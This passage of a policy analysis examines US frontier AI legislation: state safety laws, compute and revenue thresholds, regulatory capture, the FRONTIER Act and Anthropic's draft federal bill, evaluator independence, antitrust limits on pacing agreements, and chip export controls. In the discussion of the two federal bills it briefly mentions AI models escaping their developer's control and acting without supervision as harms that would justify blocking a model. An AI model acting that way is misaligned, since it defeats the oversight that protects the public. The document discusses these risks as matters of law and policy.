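| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
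| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit and a yearly filing | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |

SB 1047 was the strictest of these bills, though it would not have required a license. Developers would have assessed their own models, but the bill would have barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The fine for a first violation could have reached $30 million for a model that cost $300 million in computation.

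Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, because the original developer could be held responsible for what others did with them. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, saying it would hurt start-ups. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature made most of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. So the large developer most supportive of the bill had used its influence to get rid of the proposed agency, which a company trying to build a licensing barrier would have wanted to keep.

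Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection implies that the bill left out too many small developers, which is nearly the opposite of the capture complaint.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. Anthropic endorsed it and noted that leading developers already did much of what it required. The following month David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements. Meta called the law a positive step. Chamber of Progress, a trade group with Google among its funders, opposed it, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that states were taking over Congress's job.

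New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that resembled SB 1047. It would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, pressed for changes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it. The investors behind Leading the Future had opposed the bill and went on to spend heavily against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

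Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. About a week after the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

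The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a clause that comes close to requiring a licence. The version that the state senate passed forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill gives the agency no power to reject the statement because a model is unsafe, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The clause is therefore a registration requirement, although a later legislature could turn it into a licensing requirement more easily than it could create one from nothing.

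Lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws so similar that they amount to a national standard, unless Congress overrides them. "National standard" is the better description, because a developer that meets the Illinois requirements will have done most of what it needs to do to comply with the other two states' laws.

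### Which companies the tests cover

The three laws in force or about to take effect classify developers by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the full set of duties.

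The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that Illinois now covers. Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly covered too. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind is assessed on the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, and xAI on that of SpaceX, which now owns it. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba pass the revenue test easily. Whether they are covered depends on how much computation they have used, which developers do not always disclose.

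The revenue does not have to come from AI. A carmaker or bank that trained a frontier model would therefore be covered from the start, even as a newcomer to the industry. But a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars from investors and sold almost nothing would escape the full duties, however capable its model was. Exempting such laboratories helps new competitors, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds because low revenue does not make a model safer.

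In Illinois, developers below $500 million must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and protect employees who raise concerns. But the main fines apply only to large developers.

For a company just above the threshold of $500 million in revenue, the cost is noticeable but small. If the yearly audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue, and a first fine of $1 million would be another 0.2 percent. Neither is likely to deter a company from growing. The audit would be a greater burden if auditors were scarce or slow, which is quite possible at first because few people have the necessary expertise.

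### How a computation threshold ages

Anderljung and colleagues liked a computation threshold partly because anyone who could afford 10^26 operations could probably also afford to comply. That becomes less true each year as computation gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $25 million in 2027 and about $6 million in 2031.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, one of Ball's (2025) main objections to regulating by model is that the rules gradually spread to smaller firms. Established companies that welcome this spread only need to discourage the legislature from updating the threshold.

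Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it once covered. Ball puts the improvement at about 400 percent a year. If, a little more cautiously, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a quarter each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 6 × 10^24 after two years. With computation also at half the price, the cost would have fallen from $100 million to about $3 million.

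If a regulator leaves the threshold alone, dangerous models will fall below it, but lowering it to catch them, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula might do, would bring in companies that spend $3 million on a model. The paper also discussed a threshold that rises as regulators learn which models are safe. That would burden small developers less, but officials would have to judge whether a new model was comparable to an old one, and the developer would know far more about the new model than they did.

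Ball notes that many thresholds would also have missed the first "reasoning" models, because much of their ability came from further training after the initial run. Illinois counts that further training too. Its wording could be read to mean that a small company that adapts a very large open-weight model inherits the computation used to train it. If so, the company would have the lighter duties but would still be exempt from the main fines.

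Adding a test based on money avoids most of these problems. SB 1047 would have stopped covering a model trained with 10^26 operations once that much computation cost less than $100 million. The $500 million revenue test exempts small companies from the full duties however cheap computation gets. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) goes further and recommends regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating their individual models. The state laws are a compromise between these approaches. Their lighter duties still depend on computation alone, so these duties will apply to more and more small developers unless the states revise the threshold. The EU's AI Act is more exposed to this problem because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk", whatever the developer's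 revenue.

### Whether the large developers got their barrier

So far, state laws have not favoured the largest developers as critics predicted. No state makes a developer wait for approval, and the most expensive duties fall on the companies that critics expected to benefit. The laws come close to exempting newcomers, which in the entry model described earlier removed the established company's commercial reason to want the rule. The companies' behaviour also fits the prediction badly. Most of the largest developers fought SB 1047, and OpenAI and Meta became friendlier to the bills as the bills became weaker.

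If industry influence distorted these laws, it more likely weakened them, which would be corrosive capture. The cuts to the RAISE Act are the clearest example, but calling them capture would require showing that the original bill was better for the public. Reasonable people disagreed about that for reasons unrelated to industry pressure. For instance, a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models leaves developers unsure what a court will later consider reasonable.

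Anthropic may have gained a little from SB 53, since it already published a safety framework and could no longer lose business by being more careful than its competitors. But those competitors include some of the richest companies in the world, and a requirement to publish and follow a safety plan is unlikely to drive any of them out of the market.

A barrier to entry could still come later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading American developers all proposed bodies that could limit access to dangerous models. Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. Altman, who had rejected prior approval a year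 earlier, proposed an international forum to certify companies and countries. Axios points out that such a process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for established companies.

All three say they want to cover only the small number of models that could cause a catastrophe. But if models keep getting cheaper to build at the rate Ball describes, small companies will soon be able to make models as capable as today's frontier models. Requiring these companies to get approval could put many of them out of business, while exempting them because of their size would let them release the same kind of model without the review that large companies must go through.

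## Safety proposals that limit regulators or competition among developers

A company can gain from a safety argument even without a licensing law. It can back a mild federal law that bars states from regulating developers more strictly, or it can ask to coordinate with its competitors in the name of caution, since coordination would reduce competition among them.

### Two bills that would override the states

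Federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling can serve the public if the federal rule is strong and an agency can update it. If the rule is weak, companies face lighter requirements and no longer have to fight bills in fifty state legislatures. Borrowers lost protections this way when the federal banking agencies displaced state mortgage laws.

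Two proposals from 2026 would set a ceiling on AI safety requirements. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte's office argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

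The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and that Politico published on October 16. It puts into legal language a policy framework that the company released in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the framework's timing deliberate, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk.

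| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves the evaluator | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | The Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence |
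| Who pays the evaluator | The developer may, but not according to the result | Left to conflict-of-interest rules that the department would write |
| Power to write new rules | None on evaluators or on what counts as safe | Yes, after public comment |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure, evaluation, incident reporting and suspension of models | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

### Stopping a dangerous model

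Anthropic's draft bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set nearly the same threshold for blocking a model. The threshold in both is 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage, according to the Act and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A model that seemed likely to kill or injure 40 people would not qualify under either. Both also count only certain causes. The draft covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

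The two differ much more on what the government can do once it sees such a danger. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop based on a preliminary finding, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep blocking the model after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

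Except to bring constitutional claims, the developer can go to court only after a final order, and the court can overturn that order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If a model earns $100 million a month, a provisional order could cost its developer about $150 million before a judge reviewed the evidence.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before a model could be blocked. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group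 Encode, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Calvin's objection is hard to answer, even though a judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, since it prompted the petition. If a law lists the drawbacks of acting but not those of waiting, the developer's lawyers will argue that Congress meant to favor the developer.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the court's role by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thinks the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, but agrees that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said that the risk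 threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with an advanced AI model may be impossible to undo. He argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He also points out that workplace safety law already works somewhat like this, because the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the company. His example suggests a compromise that neither text adopts in full, in which a judge could approve a short emergency order within hours, on preliminary evidence, and hear the developer's side soon afterwards.

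### Who checks the developers

Neither power is much use unless someone notices the danger in time. Mowshowitz expects the evaluator to be the government's only observer inside the company, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator can report bad news without harming its own interests.

Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc. They would not need a licence or have to meet any official standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

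The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator. The requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. To get a licence, the evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so that the developer cannot soften a report before officials see it. An evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

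These are improvements, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how this affects honesty in a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

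An AI evaluator would probably face even more pressure than a pollution auditor. Few developers are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's test for the largest companies, so losing one client could ruin an evaluator. The Act also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more firms to take on the work, but it removes a reason to do it carefully. Congress could reduce the pressure by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers.

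Licensing could also give established evaluators an advantage over new ones. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on barriers to entry in the evaluation market and on whether evaluators are independent.

The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the precautions would pass. The developer and its customers would receive most of the benefits, but other people might bear most of the loss. The developer would also be the obvious source for the benefit estimate.

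### Updating the rules and overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for evaluators and for developers' safety plans, and would then review the safety plan requirements every year. Anthropic's draft has nothing similar. Hashim writes that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have to come from Congress. He considers this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be fully able to improve itself as soon as next year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

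Rulemaking lets companies lobby the agency as well as Congress. But they would have to make at least part of their case in public comments, and a later official could correct a bad rule. Without rulemaking, any favour a company gets into the statute will probably stay there for years.

Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers are covered, but cannot lower them. Raising them can keep small developers exempt as computing gets cheaper, but the Under Secretary could not extend coverage to a small company that built a dangerous model with less computation.

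FRONTIER bars states from imposing new obligations concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting on any AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. A cheap but dangerous model could therefore fall below the federal threshold and also be exempt from state law on all three subjects. The same clause would stop a state from requiring its own approval before a model's release. It does not affect general laws, such as consumer protection, or laws that protect children.

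The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI as the clause's targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because it forbids "new substantive obligations" and a court might decide that a law already in force is not new. The clause also has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for only three years. The sponsors should restore that limit, because it would have forced Congress to check whether the federal system was working.

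Still, FRONTIER gives the public substantial protections in return for the lost state laws, at least with regard to the largest developers. None of the three states has an emergency power like the Secretary's or requires an assessment every six months. The Act also sets fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company trying to escape regulation would therefore probably prefer the state laws.

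Anthropic's draft offers less and would override more state authority. It would displace state rules on the same subjects and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Hashim does think the draft improves on FRONTIER with good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

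Cimino said that Anthropic accepts preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He noted that the draft kept state rules on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and he promised to revise it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this response was better than standing by the original wording but still unacceptable, because the draft was not a very strong standard. He was right about the published terms. A federal law that overrides the states' evaluation rules while accepting self-certified evaluators is weaker than what Illinois has already passed.

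### Does the draft prevent political abuse?

Anthropic has good reason to fear a government that can shut down a model at will. Hashim, a harsh critic of the draft, describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, could keep a model off the market for more than a month before a court could judge whether the evidence justified it. A strong emergency power is also open to capture, because customers can switch to another model in a few minutes and a competitor with friends in the administration could benefit enormously from a shutdown.

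Anthropic's fear of federal abuse justifies requiring a judge's approval. It also gives some support to denying the department the power to license evaluators, because a hostile official could revoke the licence of an evaluator that had cleared an unpopular company's model. It does not explain the one-sided list of harms for the court to consider, since a judge who weighed both sides would still be a check on the government. Nor does it explain overriding the states, which have no part in federal abuse.

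The draft would also have done little about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which was based on supply-chain risk rather than an imminent catastrophe from one of its models. Cimino said the draft leaves the government's other national security powers in place. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. These descriptions can both be true if the ban covers only suspensions on catastrophic-risk grounds. FRONTIER has such a ban, which applies even to the president. Neither the draft nor FRONTIER would stop an administration from punishing a developer for some other stated reason.

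Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first. The draft is consistent with that, but also with careless drafting and a sincere fear of abuse. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is at most an attempt at corrosive capture, because Congress has not adopted it and Anthropic has said it will change the wording.

### Amodei's explanation

On December 7, Dario Amodei gave his own account of the draft in a long post replying to Bullock. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI safety laws but that people should now judge the company by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for the text, and that Amodei said his team had gone beyond its intended task.

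According to a Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had made a partial text look like a complete bill, and its preemption language was too broad. He said he had not read the text himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real campaign, he said, he would read every word twice and spend weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

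Amodei contrasted this with his work on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He believed the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he wrote several alternative structures for it himself, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. After California passed SB 53 the following year, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei said the company had played a key role in the Illinois law.

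These facts make it less likely that Amodei personally planned a weak federal law, but they do not rule out the company's involvement, since a legislator can copy a clause whether or not a chief executive has read it. The state campaigns also seem inconsistent with the federal text, which would have overridden much of what Anthropic was asking those states to pass. The company may see state laws as a way to pressure Congress, or its state and federal teams may not have been working from the same plan.

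People who dislike AI regulation had a different complaint about the post. One of them, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company was drafting American law and accused Amodei of trying to control who could develop AI. Others said he wanted to suppress open-weight competitors. Safety advocates had accused his company of making the rules too weak to stop anyone. The draft supports the advocates' accusation better, because it would mainly have protected every large developer from being shut down.

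### Safety work as a reason to go without a law

A company can also resist oversight by pointing to the safety work it already does. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technologies meant to protect the public can also help companies influence the law. Some help a company avoid existing rules. A company that trains on synthetic data, for instance, may claim that privacy law no longer covers what it does. Companies can use others, such as safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods meant to make a model behave as intended), to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

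Yew and Judge's argument can hold even when the safety work is genuine. A good evaluation can make a model safer and also lead a legislator to think no law is necessary. But the argument is easy to overuse, because almost any precaution could count as a tactic. Someone applying it to a particular company would need to show that the company used its safety work to oppose a rule, and that the rule would have achieved something the voluntary work did not.

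Companies' voluntary practices seem to have influenced the laws that passed. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The industry may have set the limits of what could pass, or legislators may have sensibly preferred duties that companies had already shown they could meet.

The White House has endorsed voluntary oversight of AI. Companies can change a voluntary test in weeks, and a start-up that cannot afford the test does not break the law by skipping it. But a company can also leave when the arrangement becomes expensive, which is likely to be when a test has found a serious problem. Voluntary oversight is most useful as preparation for a law. If Congress overrides state laws and offers only voluntary oversight in return, companies' promises will replace their enforceable duties.

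### Agreeing to slow down

A developer that fears its own technology may still hesitate to slow down alone, because its competitors would take its customers. In September 2026, Amodei argued for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI called for common standards. In October, Cimino said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

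An example shows why an agreement might help. Suppose two developers each choose between a fast pace and a careful one. If both are careful, each earns 10. If both are fast, they spend more on computing power and each earns 7. If only one is fast, it earns 14 and the careful one earns 4. Each developer earns more by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and earn 7 instead of 10.

An agreement to be careful therefore raises each company's profit by 3. It also reduces the danger to everyone else, but customers wait longer for better models and pay more for existing ones. If customers lose 9, whether the agreement is good for society depends on how much harm it prevents.

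| Effect of the agreement | Serious danger | Slight danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' profits | +6 | +6 |
| Customers | −9 | −9 |
| Harm prevented | +6 | +1 |
| Total | +3 | −2 |

The companies gain 6 in both cases, so their enthusiasm for the agreement is not evidence of how large the danger is. The same was true of the established company that wanted a costly safety rule. An ordinary cartel raises profits in much the same way, when its members produce less or improve their products more slowly.

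A safety agreement also resembles a cartel in how it must be enforced. Each company could still raise its profit from 10 to 14 by secretly going fast, so each needs to know what the other is doing. Stigler showed in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that cartels depend on catching members who secretly cut prices. A safety agreement would need similar information about training runs and release plans, and competitors who share that information can also use it to avoid competing on ordinary products.

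In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to make cars cleaner than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. A common AI safety standard could similarly reduce competition on safety if developers agreed not to exceed it.

There are also good reasons not to dismiss a limit on the pace of AI development as a cartel. A cartel harms its customers by overcharging them. The victims of an unsafe race may be people who never bought anything from the developers. Competition does not protect these people, and if the danger is serious, more of it can make them worse off. Critics of pacing therefore need some estimate of how large the danger is, just as its supporters do.

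### How far an antitrust exemption should go

American antitrust law gives companies little room to restrain competition for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI developers that agreed among themselves to delay their models could expect courts to reject a similar defence.

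A White House endorsement would not protect developers from antitrust liability for agreeing to limit competition. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their plan to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave no immunity.

Even without an antitrust exemption, developers can each slow down on their own or lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. Courts generally judge joint research and technical standards case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The common standards OpenAI has called for therefore raise fewer legal problems than a joint limit on the pace of development. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have addressed the antitrust question in a bill.

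The case for a narrow antitrust exemption is strongest for sharing information about danger. If one developer discovers that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, its competitors should learn of this quickly, without any of the companies fearing a lawsuit over the warning. An exemption could also let developers agree to pause a certain kind of training until they can control a specific danger. It should not cover prices, customers, wages, or the release dates of models that do not pose that danger.

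The Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate in an emergency under government supervision, is a model for an AI antitrust exemption. Before such an agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose. Government officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it. An AI exemption would need these protections, and the text of any agreement should also be public. Smaller developers should be able to join on equal terms or stay out without penalty. Someone other than the developers should decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify an agreement, because the companies profit from slowing down together even if the danger is not that serious.

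A speed limit on AI development that covered only American companies would also give foreign developers time to catch up. The companies that agreed to it would then have another reason to want those developers to have fewer advanced chips.

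## Export controls on AI chips and who gains from them

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The limits help American AI developers, whose Chinese competitors need the same chips, and hurt Nvidia, which designs most of them. Nvidia has accused Anthropic of supporting the limits to get ahead of other AI developers. But Nvidia has lobbied for looser limits, which would directly increase its own profits.

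### How a chip control works

BIS first has to decide which chips are powerful enough to restrict. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

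The main category of restricted chips starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. It also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they perform well for their size. Otherwise a designer could avoid the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

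Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the buyer. China is one of several countries under a US arms embargo, and some rules also cover companies elsewhere whose parent is headquartered in one of them. The United States claims authority even over chips that Nvidia's suppliers make in Taiwan, because they are made with American technology.

BIS decides on licence applications according to a published policy. It almost always refuses under a "presumption of denial", may approve or refuse under "case-by-case review", and usually approves under a "presumption of approval". The government can therefore change how many chips China gets by changing this policy, without changing which chips need a licence.

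Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s under these controls could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

### From the first rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

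The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover most of those. In December 2024, BIS issued two more rules to limit China's ability to produce advanced chips itself (Faegre Drinker, 2024).

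In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and also controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. BIS would presume denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. For most of the rest, it would presume approval until a country reached its cap, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains.

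A company could get around a country's cap by becoming a trusted operator, or "validated end user". Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that only companies headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for the better, "universal" version of this status. The limits below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

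| Buyer | Headquarters | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal trusted operator | United States or a close ally | At least 75% of its advanced chips must stay in allied countries |
| National trusted operator | Any country not of concern | Up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years |
| Buyers without trusted status | Outside the close allies | Up to 50,000 advanced chips per country |

A universal operator with two million advanced chips could have put 500,000 of them in middle-tier countries, as many as ten such countries combined could import under their caps. A Malaysian or Emirati cloud company could not have obtained universal status, however good its security was. A Japanese company was eligible, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google were best placed because they already had many data centres in allied countries and could easily afford to meet the security requirements.

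Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that the AI diffusion rule was partly meant to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and countries it trusted. The research firm SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft regulatory capture" in the title of its analysis. That charge fits the rule's likely effect on Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft may still have preferred to have no rule at all. In February 2025 it publicly asked the new Trump administration to loosen the rule, arguing that the caps would push middle-tier countries toward Chinese suppliers.

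Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule never took practical effect, so nobody can measure how its caps would have affected competition.

### Selling H200s to China

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In 2025 it first required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and then agreed to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also notes that no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China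 leading American chips when the administration asked for public advice on AI that March.

In January 2026 BIS did the same for a much better chip, the Nvidia H200. Its new rule moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than three times the level at which the main controls begin.

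The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American customers. It must also certify that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, so if Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could sell at most 500,000 to China. Finally, it must certify that the buyer will keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely and that an independent American laboratory checks samples of each shipment.

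BIS's condition that American orders come first resembles the GAIN AI bill of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. BIS justifies its condition on security grounds, saying that China's computing capacity should not exceed America's, but the condition also directly benefits American companies that buy a lot of chips.

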